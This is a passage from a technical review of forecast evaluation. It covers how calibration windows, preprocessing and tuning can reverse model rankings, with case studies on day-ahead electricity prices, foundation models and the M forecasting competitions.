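Shortening the window raises the error by 2% to 3% when there is no break and halves it when there is a large one. The third row shows that a break in the noise alone is no reason to discard old data. Pesaran and Timmermann also tested a method that estimates the date and size of the break and then applies the theoretical formula for the best window. It usually did slightly worse than dropping all the pre-break data, because the estimates were too imprecise.

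Newer methods try to detect when a shorter window is worthwhile. *Adaptive Window Selection for Financial Risk Forecasting* (2026) works through a case with 500 observations and a shift in the mean halfway. The 500-day average lies midway between the old and new means, so its squared distance from the 250-day average is about $\delta^2/4$. The method picks the shorter window if this distance exceeds a threshold. By the formula above, with $\sigma^2=100$, the longer window is better only if the shift is smaller than about 0.9. *Rolling Window Selection in FAR Models with Structural Instabilities* (2026) chooses windows for regressions whose inputs are estimates of hidden factors. The chosen windows forecast almost as well as the full sample when the process is stable. Under a break or a gradual drift, they cut the relative root mean squared error by at least 0.28 compared with the full sample.

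*High-dimensional forecasting with known knowns and known unknowns* (2024) concludes that no fully satisfactory procedure for choosing the window length seems to exist. It notes that finance researchers commonly use rolling windows of 60 or 120 months, and that before the financial crisis these windows covered only calm years and made the future look less uncertain than it was. Some forecasters average forecasts from several windows instead of choosing one.

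### Learning curves

A learning curve plots a model's error or rank against the amount of data used to fit it. In 2018, Makridakis and colleagues found that statistical methods beat machine learning on 1,045 monthly series from the M3 forecasting competition, the longest of which had 144 observations. In *Machine Learning vs Statistical Methods for Time Series Forecasting*, Cerqueira, Torgo and Soares (2019) suspected that the result depended on the series being this short, and repeated the comparison with longer ones.

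Cerqueira and colleagues took 90 series and cut each to 1,000 observations. They compared five statistical methods, including ARIMA and exponential smoothing, with five machine-learning methods, including random forests and a rule-based regression. They first fitted every model on 18 observations and forecast the 19th, then fitted on 19 and forecast the 20th, and so on to the end of the series. At each step they ranked the ten models on each series and averaged the ranks over the 90 series.

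For forecasts one step ahead, the statistical methods ranked ahead when the models had up to about 144 observations, which agrees with the earlier study. With more data, the machine-learning methods overtook them. For forecasts of the next 18 values, the machine-learning methods only matched the statistical ones, even with more data. They made these longer forecasts by feeding each prediction back in as an input, and a different approach might have worked better.

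The crossover is clear for the groups but small for individual models. Averaged over all sample sizes, the rule-based regression had the best one-step rank at 5.11, followed by ARIMA at 5.26, while ten equally good models would each average 5.5. For 18-step forecasts, ARIMA ranked first at 4.77. The experiment included no neural networks. Because the window only expands, all large-sample forecasts fall late in the series, so the curve can't fully separate the effect of more data from that of a different period.

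More data doesn't always reverse a ranking. *Rethinking deep learning* (2025) compared linear regression with two kinds of neural network for predicting how much water is stored on land. Switching from monthly to daily data raised the networks' training set from 55,620 to 375,435 points, but they didn't overtake linear regression. However, the targets were 30-day moving averages, so the averages for neighbouring days shared 29 of their 30 values. The number of independent examples therefore grew much less than the number of points.

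Foundation models need no calibration window on the new series. In *When Do Foundation Models Pay Off*, Jerome and Simon (2026) looked for the break-even point, the amount of training data at which a classical method first matches the best foundation model. On 30 datasets, they compared six foundation models, used without any fitting, with a seasonal naive forecast, exponential smoothing, ARIMA and XGBoost. They fitted the classical methods on 2% to 100% of the training data.

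| Result | Datasets | Training samples at break-even |
|---|---|---|
| A foundation model leads at every size | 16 | none |
| A classical method catches up with 5% of the data or less | 6 | 21 to 6,324 |
| A classical method catches up with 20% or more | 8 | 24 to 22,177 |

Fewer of these are real reversals than the table suggests. On 10 of the 14 datasets with a break-even point, a classical method already won at the smallest size on which it could be fitted, so the experiment shows no reversal. On two others, M4-Daily and Sunspot, a classical method led with half the data, but a foundation model led again with all of it. The comparison also picks the best of six foundation models and the best of four classical methods by their test results, which gives the foundation models more chances to win by luck.

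The classical methods also had limited room to improve. To save computing time, Jerome and Simon fitted exponential smoothing and ARIMA on at most the latest 200 samples. On a long dataset, 2% of the training data already exceeds 200 samples, so only XGBoost could benefit from more data, and they ran it with fixed settings. Better-tuned classical models that used all the data might have overtaken the foundation models on more datasets.

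Jerome and Simon also tried to predict the outcome from simple properties of each dataset, such as its length and the strength of its seasonality. Their predictions were right for 40% of the datasets, but always guessing the most common outcome would have been right for 53%. They found one dependable rule, which applies to seasonal series with fewer than 700 training samples. When the classical methods had less than a fifth of that history, they either lost to a foundation model or had too little data to be fitted.

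In this experiment, a foundation model's error is the same at every training size because the model always receives all the history it can take as context. *What a Forecasting Leaderboard Can Establish* (2026) tested the effect of shorter context by running four foundation models on 70 forecasting tasks, first with each model's standard context and then with only 512 steps. The shorter context raised the error by 15.3% for both TimesFM-2.5 and Toto and by 6.2% for Moirai-2.0, but had no clear effect on Chronos-Bolt. The top ten models on the leaderboard it examined are within 11.8% of each other, so changing this setting alone could move a model from first place to below tenth.

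### How a search over windows produces false winners

Researchers usually don't know the best window in advance, so they try several. The more they try, the more likely one is to favour a model by luck. *Which Past Matters* (2026) trained twelve transformers for stock prediction, varying the months of history used for training and how that history was sampled. At a five-minute horizon, six months of training data did best under three of the four sampling methods, and 24 months did best under the fourth. At horizons of 20 minutes or longer, the leading models used 12 or 24 months. The paper acknowledges that it picked these winners after seeing the test results.

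Rossi and Inoue measured how often such a search finds a false winner. They simulated series of 200 observations on which two models forecast equally well. For each window, they computed the Diebold-Mariano statistic, which is the average difference in the models' losses divided by its standard error. A researcher who chooses one window in advance and declares a winner when the statistic lies outside ±1.96 is wrong in about 5% of samples. When Rossi and Inoue tried every window from 30 to 170 observations and kept the most extreme result, they found a false winner 17.5% of the time. With two other common tests, the rates were 20% and 25%.

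Even a search over five windows gave false winners 13% to 15% of the time. The rate would be 23% for five independent tests, but the windows share much of their data, so their results tend to agree.

Rossi and Inoue's remedy is to make the search part of the test. They compute the statistic for every window between 15% and 85% of the sample and summarise the results in one of two ways:

- The sup test takes the largest absolute value. At the 5% level, it must exceed 2.754 instead of 1.96.
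- The average test takes the mean of the absolute values, which must exceed 1.739.

In the simulation with equally good models, the sup test found a false winner 2.9% of the time and the average test 4.1%. However, both tests are less likely to detect some real differences than a test that uses one well-chosen window. When one model was better only until observation 120, a test with a 20-observation window detected the difference 69% of the time. With a 120-observation window, it did so only 5% of the time, because the test forecasts started just as the advantage ended. The sup test detected the difference 30% of the time and the average test 5%.

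These tests check for a difference at some window. A stricter test is whether one model wins at every window. For models estimated on short rolling windows of fixed length, Rossi and Inoue test this by comparing the smallest absolute value of the statistic with 1.96. If the ranking reverses within the range, the statistic changes sign and its smallest absolute value will be near zero, so the test identifies no robust winner.

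They applied the sup and average tests to exchange rates, which economic models have long struggled to forecast better than a random walk, the forecast that the rate won't change. One of their models uses the difference between two countries' interest rates. With a rolling window of 120 months, as in an earlier study, this model added significant information to the random walk for two of eight currencies, those of Canada and Italy. The sup test found significant information for six of the eight. Most of the gains appeared with short windows, which suggests that the relationship between interest rates and exchange rates is unstable. But the average test was significant only for Canada, so the evidence for most of these currencies depends on particular windows. Adding information to the random walk is also a weaker result than having a lower error than it.

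The starting date of the test period causes a similar problem. With an expanding window, it determines both how much data the first forecast uses and which forecasts are evaluated. Hansen and Timmermann (2012), in *Choice of Sample Split in Out-of-Sample Forecast Evaluation*, compared a benchmark with a larger model that contains it. They showed that researchers who try every starting date from 10% to 90% of the way through the sample, testing at the 5% level, will find a false improvement 15% of the time when the larger model has one extra parameter and nearly 22% of the time when it has five.

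False improvements appear most often when the test period starts late and is short, while a test is most likely to detect a real improvement when the period starts early. Hansen and Timmermann's corrected test uses the smallest p-value over all starting dates. For a model with one extra parameter, that p-value must fall below 1.3% to be significant at the 5% level.

Hansen and Timmermann tried this on monthly US stock returns from 1926 to 2010. A model that used the gap between the yields of lower-rated and top-rated corporate bonds had a p-value of 3.4% at its best starting date, but after correcting for the search over starting dates, it wasn't significant even at the 10% level. A model based on dividends, with a smallest p-value below 0.1%, remained significant after the correction. For US inflation, adding four broad economic indicators to a simple autoregressive model gave a smallest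 p-value of about 2%, which wasn't significant after the correction. They point out that a research field can produce the same bias even if each researcher tries only one starting date, provided that the striking results are the ones others hear about.

### The trap in MASE

The calibration window can also reverse a ranking without changing a single forecast. The denominator of MASE comes from the fitting data, so it changes with the window. Suppose the last year was calm and the three years before it were volatile. In this invented example, model A learns from one year and model B from four, and both forecast the same test period:

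| | Model A (one year) | Model B (four years) |
|---|---|---|
| MAE on the test period | 6.0 | 6.4 |
| Naive error on the fitting data | 5.0 | 8.0 |
| MASE | 1.20 | 0.80 |
| Naive error on the test period | 7.0 | 7.0 |
| rMAE | 0.86 | 0.91 |

Model A has the lower error, but MASE makes model B look a third better. The rMAE ranks them correctly because its denominator comes from the test period and is the same for both models.

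Using the same window for every model removes this problem on a single series, but the choice of window can still change the ranking when researchers average MASE over several series. Suppose model A has an MAE of 4 on the first series and 6 on the second, and model B has 6 and 5. If the naive error over the last year of fitting data is 4 for both series, A has the lower average MASE, 1.25 against 1.38. If the first series was more volatile in earlier years, a four-year window might raise its naive error to 10 while the second's stays at 4. B then has the lower average, 0.93 against 0.95. The forecasts are the same in both cases, but the longer window gives less weight to the first series, on which A is better.

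Jerome and Simon computed the MASE denominator once from the full training data and used it for every model and training size. Researchers who compare calibration windows with MASE need to do the same, because otherwise the denominator changes with the window.

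## Electricity prices: where all three choices have been measured

Researchers who forecast day-ahead electricity prices have varied the calibration window, the preprocessing and the tuning on the same few markets, often with the same linear model. Their results show how large an effect each choice has on one kind of data and how the choices interact.

### What the day-ahead auction means for forecasters

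The auction that sets tomorrow's 24 prices closes around midday today, so a forecaster can't use tomorrow's 9:00 price to forecast the 10:00 price. All 24 forecasts start from the same information: past prices, official forecasts of tomorrow's demand, wind and solar power, and recent fuel prices. Researchers usually fit either 24 separate regressions, one per hour, or one network with 24 outputs. Either way, a calibration window of 728 days contains 17,472 prices but provides only 728 examples for each hour.

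The data are also unstable. In the markets Lago and colleagues study, spikes are rare in the Nordic countries but very common in Belgium and France, while German prices fall to zero or below more often than prices elsewhere. The general level can change too. Serafin and Nitka (2025) report in *Data-driven Calibration Sample Selection and Forecast Combination in Electricity Price Forecasting* that the range of German and Spanish prices in 2022–2024 was roughly ten times what it had been. A 728-day window that ends in January 2024 includes most of 2022, the worst year of the European energy crisis.

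### Averaging forecasts from several windows

A short window adapts quickly after a break, and a long one gives more precise estimates. To combine these advantages, Hubicka, Marcjasz and Weron proposed in 2019 to fit the same model on several windows and average the forecasts. Their usual set has three short windows (56, 84 and 112 days) and three long ones (714, 721 and 728 days).

Averaging works because the errors partly cancel. Suppose two forecasts have errors that average zero, with standard deviations $s_1$ and $s_2$ and correlation $\rho$. The RMSE of their average is

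$$\tfrac12\sqrt{s_1^2+s_2^2+2\rho s_1s_2}.$$

Averaging forecasts from two calibration windows can improve accuracy when the windows have very different lengths, because their errors are less correlated. For example, suppose the long window has an RMSE of 8 and the short one 9. If their errors have a correlation of 0.7, the average has an RMSE of 7.84, which is better than either window alone. If the correlation is 0.99, the average has an RMSE of 8.48, which is worse than the long window alone. Windows of 727 and 728 days share all but one day, so their forecasts are almost the same and averaging them gains almost nothing.

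This is why a simple average over every window from 56 to 728 days isn't ideal. More than nine in ten of its 673 forecasts come from windows longer than 112 days, so it mostly reflects the long windows. In the six-window average, the short windows have half of the total weight.

Marcjasz, Serafin and Weron (2018) also let the weights vary, giving more weight to the windows whose forecasts were more accurate the day before. According to Lago and colleagues, the combinations in both studies significantly beat even the single window that turned out best on the test data. The window with the lowest average error isn't the best one every day, so combining forecasts from several windows can beat using that window throughout.

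However, later work cited by Uniejewski and Maciejowska (2022) in *LASSO Principal Component Averaging* found that the six-window recipe has to be adapted to each market. They propose an automatic method instead. It summarises the 673 forecasts in principal components, which are weighted sums that capture most of the differences among them, and then uses a Lasso regression on the latest 182 days to set each component's weight. Over 916 test days in four markets, it had a lower MAE than the simple averages.

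### Choosing past days that resemble tomorrow

Averaging still uses the most recent days, whatever happened on them. Other researchers drop the days that don't resemble the present. Nasiadka and colleagues do this with a method that detects change points, the dates on which the mean or variance of a series shifts:

1. Search the latest 728 days for up to 12 change points.
2. Take the prices since the latest change point and find the range that contains the middle 95% of them.
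3. Discard every earlier segment whose median price falls outside that range.
4. Fit the model on the remaining days.

They tested this on the same German data and the same regression as ARHNN, the method that selects similar days. The table gives the RMSEs, including the cases that nobody ran:

| Days used for fitting | Standardized prices | Asinh prices |
|---|---|---|
| Latest 728 days | 8.29 | 7.73 |
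| Average of six windows | 8.03 | 7.10 |
| Days selected by change points | not tested | 7.60 |
| Average of three short windows and the change-point forecast | not tested | 7.08 |
| Similar days (ARHNN) | 7.86 | not tested |

Change-point selection beat every individual window, including the 233-day window that was best on the test data. But its 0.13 advantage over the 728-day window wasn't statistically significant, and averaging six windows gained much more. The gain from averaging also depends on preprocessing. It lowers the RMSE by 0.26 on standardized prices and by 0.63 on asinh prices, so testing only on standardized prices would underestimate the gain on asinh prices by more than half.

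ARHNN, short for autoregressive hybrid nearest neighbours, selects individual days instead of whole segments. Serafin and Nitka describe it as follows:

1. Describe tomorrow by a set of inputs, such as the latest prices, fuel prices, and expected demand minus wind and solar power. Find the $k$ past days with the most similar values.
2. Fit the regression on those $k$ days only.
3. Repeat this for each day of a past validation period with many values of $k$, and record the $k$ that gave the smallest error on each day.
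4. Forecast tomorrow with each of the recorded values and average the forecasts.

They updated the regression's inputs and compared ARHNN with the earlier approaches in Germany, Spain and New England from 2021 to 2024. These are the German RMSEs:

| Days used for fitting | 2021 | 2022 | 2023 | 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Latest 728 days | 28.4 | 50.5 | 29.3 | 36.8 |
| Average of all 673 windows | 25.3 | 45.1 | 27.2 | 34.5 |
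| Average of six windows | 23.8 | 43.8 | 23.9 | 34.8 |
| ARHNN | 23.3 | 41.9 | 22.6 | 34.0 |

ARHNN had the lowest RMSE in 11 of the 12 combinations of market and year. The exception was Spain in 2023, where the six-window average had an RMSE of 17.2 and ARHNN had 17.4. In Germany, most of the improvement comes from averaging. The six-window average cuts the error of the single 728-day window by 5% to 18%, and ARHNN then cuts it by another 2% to 5%.

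The ranking of the simpler methods changes from year to year. In New England, the six-window average had a lower error than the single 728-day window in 2023 (14.2 against 15.9) but a higher one in 2024 (15.2 against 14.8). The best number of similar days was 100 or fewer in volatile periods and between 200 and 300 when prices were lower.

ARHNN's lead is small enough to disappear if the methods receive different inputs. With its original inputs, ARHNN had a German RMSE of 24.4 in 2021 and 35.0 in 2024. The six-window average with the new inputs had a lower RMSE in both years. Preprocessing might also matter, since Serafin and Nitka normalized their data, and the six-window average became much more accurate with asinh-transformed prices in the experiment by Nasiadka's team.

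### LEAR against a neural network in five markets

The comparison by Lago and colleagues became the standard benchmark for electricity price forecasting. It covers the Nordic market, an Illinois zone of the US market PJM, and the Belgian, French and German markets. Each has two test years, all between 2015 and 2018, so the results predate the energy crisis.

The linear model, LEAR, always uses asinh-transformed prices. Lago's team refitted it every day on windows of 56 days, 84 days, three years and four years. The shortest window has 56 examples for 247 inputs, which is too few for ordinary least squares but works with a Lasso penalty.

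The neural network always uses four years of data. Its hyperparameter search ran 1,500 TPE trials, which took about a day on a laptop. The search also chose which groups of inputs to include and how to preprocess the data, so the network's tuning and preprocessing were a single step. Lago's team repeated the search four times from different random starting points. The table reports rMAE, and the networks' column shows the lowest and highest of the four results.

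| Market | LEAR, 84 days | LEAR, 4 years | LEAR, average of 4 windows | Single networks | Average of 4 networks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nordic | 0.472 | 0.481 | 0.420 | 0.415–0.471 | 0.403 |
| PJM | 0.548 | 0.489 | 0.476 | 0.467–0.475 | 0.439 |
| Belgium | 0.669 | 0.653 | 0.604 | 0.597–0.608 | 0.573 |
| France | 0.624 | 0.597 | 0.543 | 0.562–0.585 | 0.533 |
| Germany | 0.458 | 0.437 | 0.395 | 0.395–0.413 | 0.377 |

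LEAR was more accurate with an 84-day calibration window than with a four-year one in the Nordic market but less accurate in the other four markets, by as much as 0.059 in PJM. Ranking by RMSE reverses the result in three of the five markets. The four-year window is better in the Nordic market (3.60 against 3.66), and the 84-day window is better in Belgium (16.3 against 16.4) and France (10.8 against 11.5).

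The repeated searches show how much tuning depends on luck. In the Nordic market, the four networks scored 0.471, 0.415, 0.437 and 0.438. The best LEAR model scored 0.472, so the first network barely beat it and the second beat it by 12%. All four had nearly identical errors on the validation data, so there was no basis for choosing the second one in advance. A team that ran the search once could have reported either a tie or a clear win for deep learning. The networks differed less in the other markets, by 2% to 5%.

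Lago and colleagues report that all four networks beat all four single LEAR models in every market on measures such as rMAE. Their own figures contain an exception in France, where the fourth network had a higher rMAE (0.585) than the three-year LEAR model (0.580).

Averaging changes the comparison more. The averaged LEAR beats the best single network in France (0.543 against 0.562) and ties with it in Germany. The best network can also be identified only after the results are known. Against the mean score of the four single networks, the averaged LEAR wins clearly in the Nordic market (0.420 against 0.440) and France (0.543 against 0.574), wins narrowly in Germany, and loses narrowly in PJM and Belgium. When Lago's team averaged four networks as well, the networks won by a statistically significant margin in all five markets.

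The networks' advantage depends partly on measuring absolute errors, which they were trained to minimise, whereas LEAR was trained to minimise squared errors. The averaged LEAR has a lower RMSE than the averaged networks in France (10.7 against 11.7) and Belgium (16.0 against 16.1). Lago and colleagues prefer rMAE because the cost of buying electricity is proportional to its price. They also recommend choosing a model according to the computing time available. Refitting LEAR each day takes up to 10 seconds for one calibration window and 20 to 25 seconds for all four, while the four networks take 8 to 20 minutes.

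### How the choice of Lasso penalty reverses a ranking

LEAR's only hyperparameter is the strength $\lambda$ of its Lasso penalty, but the choice of $\lambda$ can determine whether a large linear model beats a small one. With $\lambda=0$, Lasso is ordinary least squares, and a larger $\lambda$ sets more coefficients to zero.

*Regularization for electricity price forecasting* (Uniejewski, 2024) compared two ways of choosing $\lambda$. Seven-fold cross-validation splits the calibration window into seven parts and measures the model's error on each part after fitting it to the other six. The Bayesian information criterion (BIC) uses the fit on the whole window and adds a penalty for each nonzero coefficient, equal to the natural logarithm of the number of examples, or 6.6 for a 728-day window.

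Uniejewski applied both to a small model with 17 inputs (16 in Spain) and a large one with 277 (229 in Spain). The models were refitted daily from the end of 2016 to the end of 2021, each time on 728 days of data. The RMSEs are below, with the first row calculated from the percentage changes that Uniejewski reports.

| Choice of $\lambda$ | Germany, small model | Germany, large model | Spain, small model | Spain, large model |
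|---|---|---|---|---|
| No penalty | 13.55 | 12.65 | 9.78 | 10.35 |
| Cross-validation | 13.91 | 11.94 | 9.81 | 9.39 |
| BIC | 15.23 | 17.74 | 10.57 | 12.63 |

In both countries, the large model beat the small one when cross-validation was used to choose the penalty and lost when BIC was used. In Spain, the small model also won without a penalty. The large German model did much worse with BIC than with no penalty, but a moderate penalty improved it, so BIC probably selected penalties that were far too strong and removed useful inputs.

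Uniejewski also tested ridge regression, which penalises squared coefficients and shrinks them without setting any to zero. For the small German model, BIC gave a slightly lower RMSE than cross-validation, 13.53 against 13.70. For the large model, BIC was again much worse, at 22.79 against 12.02.

This study also shows how preprocessing and the calibration window can interact. Uniejewski replaced each price with the normal quantile that matches its rank in the window, and converted forecasts back by looking up the matching quantile of past prices. The converted forecasts therefore can't exceed the highest price in the window. This hardly matters in a calm market, but it makes forecasts too low when prices reach new records, as they did in 2021.

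### Benchmarks with less preparation than the new model

Researchers now routinely compare new models with LEAR and the Lago team's network, but don't always prepare these benchmarks as Lago's team did. El Mahtout and Ziel (2026), in *Electricity Price Forecasting*, combine a linear model with a small neural network. Each day, they briefly update the previous day's weights on recent data instead of retraining the model from scratch. In Germany and Spain, over two test years from January 2023, their best models had an MAE 14% to 17% lower than that of the Lago team's network.

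Differences in tuning and calibration favour the new models. Both hyperparameter searches ran 500 trials, but El Mahtout and Ziel tuned their models on two years of validation data with daily updates, while the benchmark network's search used 42 weeks and fitted each configuration once. El Mahtout and Ziel also fitted LEAR on a single two-year window instead of averaging forecasts from four windows. In the Lago team's results, averaging lowered LEAR's rMAE by 3% to 11% compared with its best single window.

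The 14% to 17% lead also comes from comparing combinations of ten models with a single network. The best single new model leads by 12% in Germany (12.33 against 13.95) and by 8% in Spain (11.57 against 12.54). Averaging four benchmark networks might have closed much of the remaining gap, because it lowered the rMAE by 5% to 8% in the Lago team's five markets. The new models probably account for some of the improvement, but less than 14% to 17%.

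El Mahtout and Ziel found that the way they trained one of their networks changed whether it beat the benchmark network. In Germany, it had an MAE of 12.39 with the day-to-day updates. Retrained from scratch each day, it scored 12.78 when they also tuned the number of epochs, 12.81 with ten epochs and 14.05 with 60. The benchmark scored 13.95, so it beat only the 60-epoch version.

They then chose hyperparameters on data from before the energy crisis and tested the models on the following three years in Germany. This tuning shortened the benchmarks' calibration window to one year. The generalized additive model in the table forecasts with a sum of smooth curves, one for each input. The figures in the table are mean absolute errors (MAEs).

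| Model | Before the crisis (January–August 2021) | Crisis (September 2021–January 2023) | After the crisis (January 2023–January 2024) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Benchmark network | 6.56 | 29.76 | 17.73 |
| Generalized additive model | 7.21 | 33.11 | 16.34 |
| LEAR | 7.88 | 32.54 | 17.01 |

Excluding the new network, the benchmark network ranks first of the three models before and during the crisis and last after it. Outdated hyperparameters may be part of the reason, since a search on 2020 prices is a poor guide to the markets of 2023. But they can't fully explain the drop, because the new network also kept its settings from that period and had the lowest error before, during and after the crisis.

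### Foundation models against specialised models

*Foundation models for electricity price forecasting and battery arbitrage* (Lipiecki and Weron, 2026) uses stronger benchmarks. It compares nine variants of foundation models with two specialised models in Germany, Poland and Spain from 2021 to 2025.

They averaged LEAR over four calibration windows of 56, 84, 728 and 1,092 days, and chose its penalty by cross-validation, as Uniejewski recommends. The longest window is three years instead of the original four because they needed the remaining year to estimate the spread of LEAR's errors. The second benchmark is a distributional neural network, which outputs a probability distribution for each hour. They tuned it every year with four searches of 500 trials, refitted the four resulting networks every day on 1,449 days of data, and combined their forecasts.

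The foundation models needed no fitting, but most of them also received 1,449 days of data as context. Moirai-2 can't use any series other than prices, so it forecast without the demand, wind and solar forecasts that the other models had. The TabPFN models use a table with one row per past day and one column per input, and infer from the rows how the inputs relate to prices. Their developers trained them only on artificial data, so the test prices can't have been in the training data.

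| Model | MAE, Germany | MAE, Poland | MAE, Spain |
|---|---|---|---|
| TabPFN-3 | 12.59 | 13.25 | 11.18 |
| Chronos-2 | 16.13 | 14.76 | 12.94 |
| TimesFM-2.5 | 18.79 | 16.82 | 13.88 |
| Moirai-2 | 21.84 | 18.21 | 15.33 |
| Distributional network | 14.58 | 14.97 | 12.66 |
| LEAR | 15.93 | 14.86 | 13.33 |

All three TabPFN variants beat both benchmarks in every market, and the differences were significant at the 1% level. They also had lower RMSE and a lower continuous ranked probability score (CRPS), which measures the error of the whole forecast distribution. TabPFN-3's CRPS was 12% to 15% below the distributional network's.

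The other foundation models were less consistent. Chronos-2 beat the distributional network in Poland but lost to it in Germany and Spain. Of the two benchmarks, LEAR had the lower MAE in Poland, and the network had the lower MAE in Germany and Spain. The network had the lower CRPS in all three markets.

Earlier studies, several of which Lipiecki and Weron review, reached more varied conclusions, partly because of the benchmarks they used. Ponyuenyong and colleagues found that foundation models cut the percentage error by up to 37% in Singapore's real-time market, but they compared them only with ARIMA and two general-purpose neural networks, on less than half a year of test data. Marchesi and colleagues found that Moirai, used without further training, was generally less accurate than the distributional network in four European markets.

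However, foundation models don't always beat a weak benchmark. Hornek and colleagues tested six of them in five European markets in 2024, and none significantly beat a simple method that splits prices into a trend and several seasonal patterns. They gave the models no forecasts of demand or renewable generation. The choice of inputs may therefore matter as much as the choice of competing models.

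### Rankings by trading profit

A battery owner buys electricity in a cheap hour and sells it in an expensive one, so the difference between the two prices matters more than their level. Lipiecki and Weron simulate a battery that can store 1 megawatt-hour, loses 5% when charging and 5% when discharging, and costs 25 euros per cycle. If the forecast prices are $\hat p_b$ for the buying hour and $\hat p_s$ for a later selling hour, the predicted profit is

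$$0.95\,\hat p_s-\frac{\hat p_b}{0.95}-25.$$

The trader picks the pair of hours with the highest predicted profit and trades if it is positive. With forecasts of 20 and 80 euros, the predicted profit is 29.9 euros. If every forecast is 20 euros too high, the MAE is 20, which is very poor, but the predicted profit falls by only about 2 euros, and the trader would usually choose the same hours. A model with large errors can therefore still be profitable.

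Serafin and Nitka ran a similar simulation with a cost of 50 euros per cycle. In none of their 12 combinations of market and year did the method with the lowest RMSE earn the most. In Germany in 2021, for example, the six-window average earned 5,534 euros and ARHNN earned 5,125. Some of these differences are too small to mean much. In Germany in 2024, ARHNN earned only 71 euros less than the most profitable method, which made about 20,600. The single-window model made only about seven trades in New England in 2021.

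Lipiecki and Weron's five-year test involves many more trades. They also vary how cautious the trader is. In the simplest strategy, the trader accepts any price. In the others, the trader sets a highest buying price and a lowest selling price from the forecast distributions, and the trade goes ahead only if both limits hold. With a 90% setting, the limits are the 95% quantile for buying and the 5% quantile for selling. With a 50% setting, they are the 75% and 25% quantiles, so fewer trades go through. These are the total profits in Germany in thousands of euros:

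| Model | MAE | No limits | 90% setting | 70% setting | 50% setting |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TabPFN-3 | 12.59 | 131.9 | 121.0 | 99.0 | 80.8 |
| TabPFN-TS-3 | 12.81 | 132.7 | 125.9 | 106.0 | 85.4 |
| Distributional network | 14.58 | 130.4 | 122.8 | 104.5 | 86.1 |
| LEAR | 15.93 | 128.8 | 115.0 | 92.6 | 74.3 |
| Chronos-2 | 16.13 | 129.7 | 122.3 | 103.2 | 85.5 |

Without price limits, the profit ranking mostly follows the accuracy ranking, but the profits are close together. Chronos-2 has an MAE 28% higher than TabPFN-3's, but trading on its forecasts earns only 2% less. A trader with perfect knowledge of the prices would have earned 143,500 euros.

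Adding price limits changes the ranking. TabPFN-3 has the lowest MAE but earns less than Chronos-2 at every setting. TabPFN-TS-3, a version adapted to time series, earns the most at the looser settings. The distributional network earns the most at the 60% and 50% settings in all three markets, and in Spain it does so from the 80% setting down.

The width of the forecast distributions may account for part of this. Wider distributions lead to looser limits, so more trades go through, and in this test looser limits brought higher total profits. The distributional network at the 80% setting completed 1,346 trades in Germany, the most among the limited strategies that Lipiecki and Weron examined in detail. They caution that such profits aren't a proper score, meaning one that forecasters can't improve by reporting a distribution they don't believe in. The network's advantage also appears only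 under strategies with lower total profits. At the 50% setting, every model in the table earns at least a third less than without limits.

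## What forecasting competitions show

In most of the comparisons so far, one team ran every model, so the result depended partly on how well that team handled models it hadn't designed. In a forecasting competition, the organisers supply the data and the scoring, and entrants prepare and tune their own methods. The forecasting researcher Spyros Makridakis has organised the best-known series, the M competitions, since 1982.

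### What a competition fixes and what it leaves free

The fifth of them, M5, asked for the daily sales of 3,049 Walmart products in ten stores, 28 days ahead. It ran on Kaggle, a website where data scientists compete for prizes. Makridakis, Spiliotis and Assimakopoulos (2020), in *The M5 Accuracy competition*, describe the procedure:

1. From 3 March 2020, teams had 1,913 days of data. They could submit forecasts of the next 28 days up to five times a day, and a public leaderboard showed how accurate they were.
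2. On 1 June, the organisers released the actual sales for those 28 days, so that teams could refit their models.
3. Teams then forecast the following 28 days, this time without any feedback.
4. Each team chose one set of forecasts. If it chose none, the system took the one that had scored best in the first phase.

The competition rules fixed the test period, error measure and deadline, but left the model, preprocessing, calibration window and tuning budget to the teams. A competition therefore stops teams from choosing settings based on their test errors, but it doesn't ensure that the models are set up and tuned equally.

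The leaderboard brings back a mild form of that problem. A team could submit 450 times in the 90 days of the first phase. Suppose its forecasts were all equally good and their leaderboard errors varied by chance around 0.60, with a standard deviation of 0.02. The best of the 450 would score about 0.54 on the leaderboard but still have an expected error of 0.60 in the final phase. Makridakis and his co-organisers warned teams against tuning their settings on the leaderboard. The final phase gave no feedback, so a team that ignored the warning mostly hurt its own final result.

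### The M3 series and the case for simple methods

The M3 competition, published in 2000, covered 3,003 series, mostly from business and economics. It mainly used the symmetric mean absolute percentage error (sMAPE), which divides each absolute error by the average size of the forecast and the actual value. Theta came first with 13.0%. An automated neural network scored 14.1%, and Naive 2, a naive forecast adjusted for seasonality, scored 15.5%. A later competition on some of the monthly series included 22 neural networks and similar methods, and none beat Theta. The best of them ranked third by sMAPE but 11th by mean absolute scaled error (MASE).

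Makridakis, Spiliotis and Assimakopoulos (2018), in *Statistical and Machine Learning forecasting methods*, returned to 1,045 of the monthly series. This was an ordinary study and not a competition, because they ran all 18 methods themselves. They first tried ten preprocessing options on a feedforward network, forecasting one month ahead over the last 18 months of each series:

| Preprocessing | sMAPE (%) | MASE |
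|---|---|---|
| None | 9.15 | 0.67 |
| Logarithm | 8.99 | 0.67 |
| Box-Cox | 8.97 | 0.67 |
| Linear trend removed | 10.43 | 0.65 |
| First differencing | 11.87 | 0.86 |
| Seasonal adjustment | 8.16 | 0.57 |
| Box-Cox, seasonal adjustment | 7.96 | 0.56 |
| Seasonal adjustment, trend removed | 9.56 | 0.56 |
| Box-Cox, trend removed | 9.07 | 0.64 |
| Box-Cox, seasonal adjustment, trend removed | 8.39 | 0.55 |

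Naive 2 had an sMAPE of 8.59%, so the network was less accurate than Naive 2 on raw data but more accurate after seasonal adjustment. No preprocessing option made the network as accurate as automatically selected exponential smoothing, which had an sMAPE of 7.19% on the original data. The statistical methods were also much less sensitive to preprocessing. A Box-Cox transformation changed their sMAPE by at most 0.15 points, while the network's best and worst options differed by 3.9 points.

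Makridakis and colleagues used the pipeline with the lowest MASE, which includes all three preprocessing steps, for all ten machine-learning methods. They chose it by the feedforward network's test errors. This favoured that network, so its defeat is more convincing, but the other nine methods had to use a pipeline chosen for a different model.

The networks were only lightly tuned. The feedforward network received between one and five past months, with the number chosen by cross-validation, so it could not compare a month with the same month a year earlier. This helps to explain why seasonal adjustment mattered so much. The two recurrent networks received three months and had identical settings for every series. More tuning could have achieved only so much, though, because the series were short. With five inputs and 11 hidden nodes, the feedforward network has 78 parameters, and even the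 longest series left only 108 months to estimate them from after the last 18 were held out for testing.

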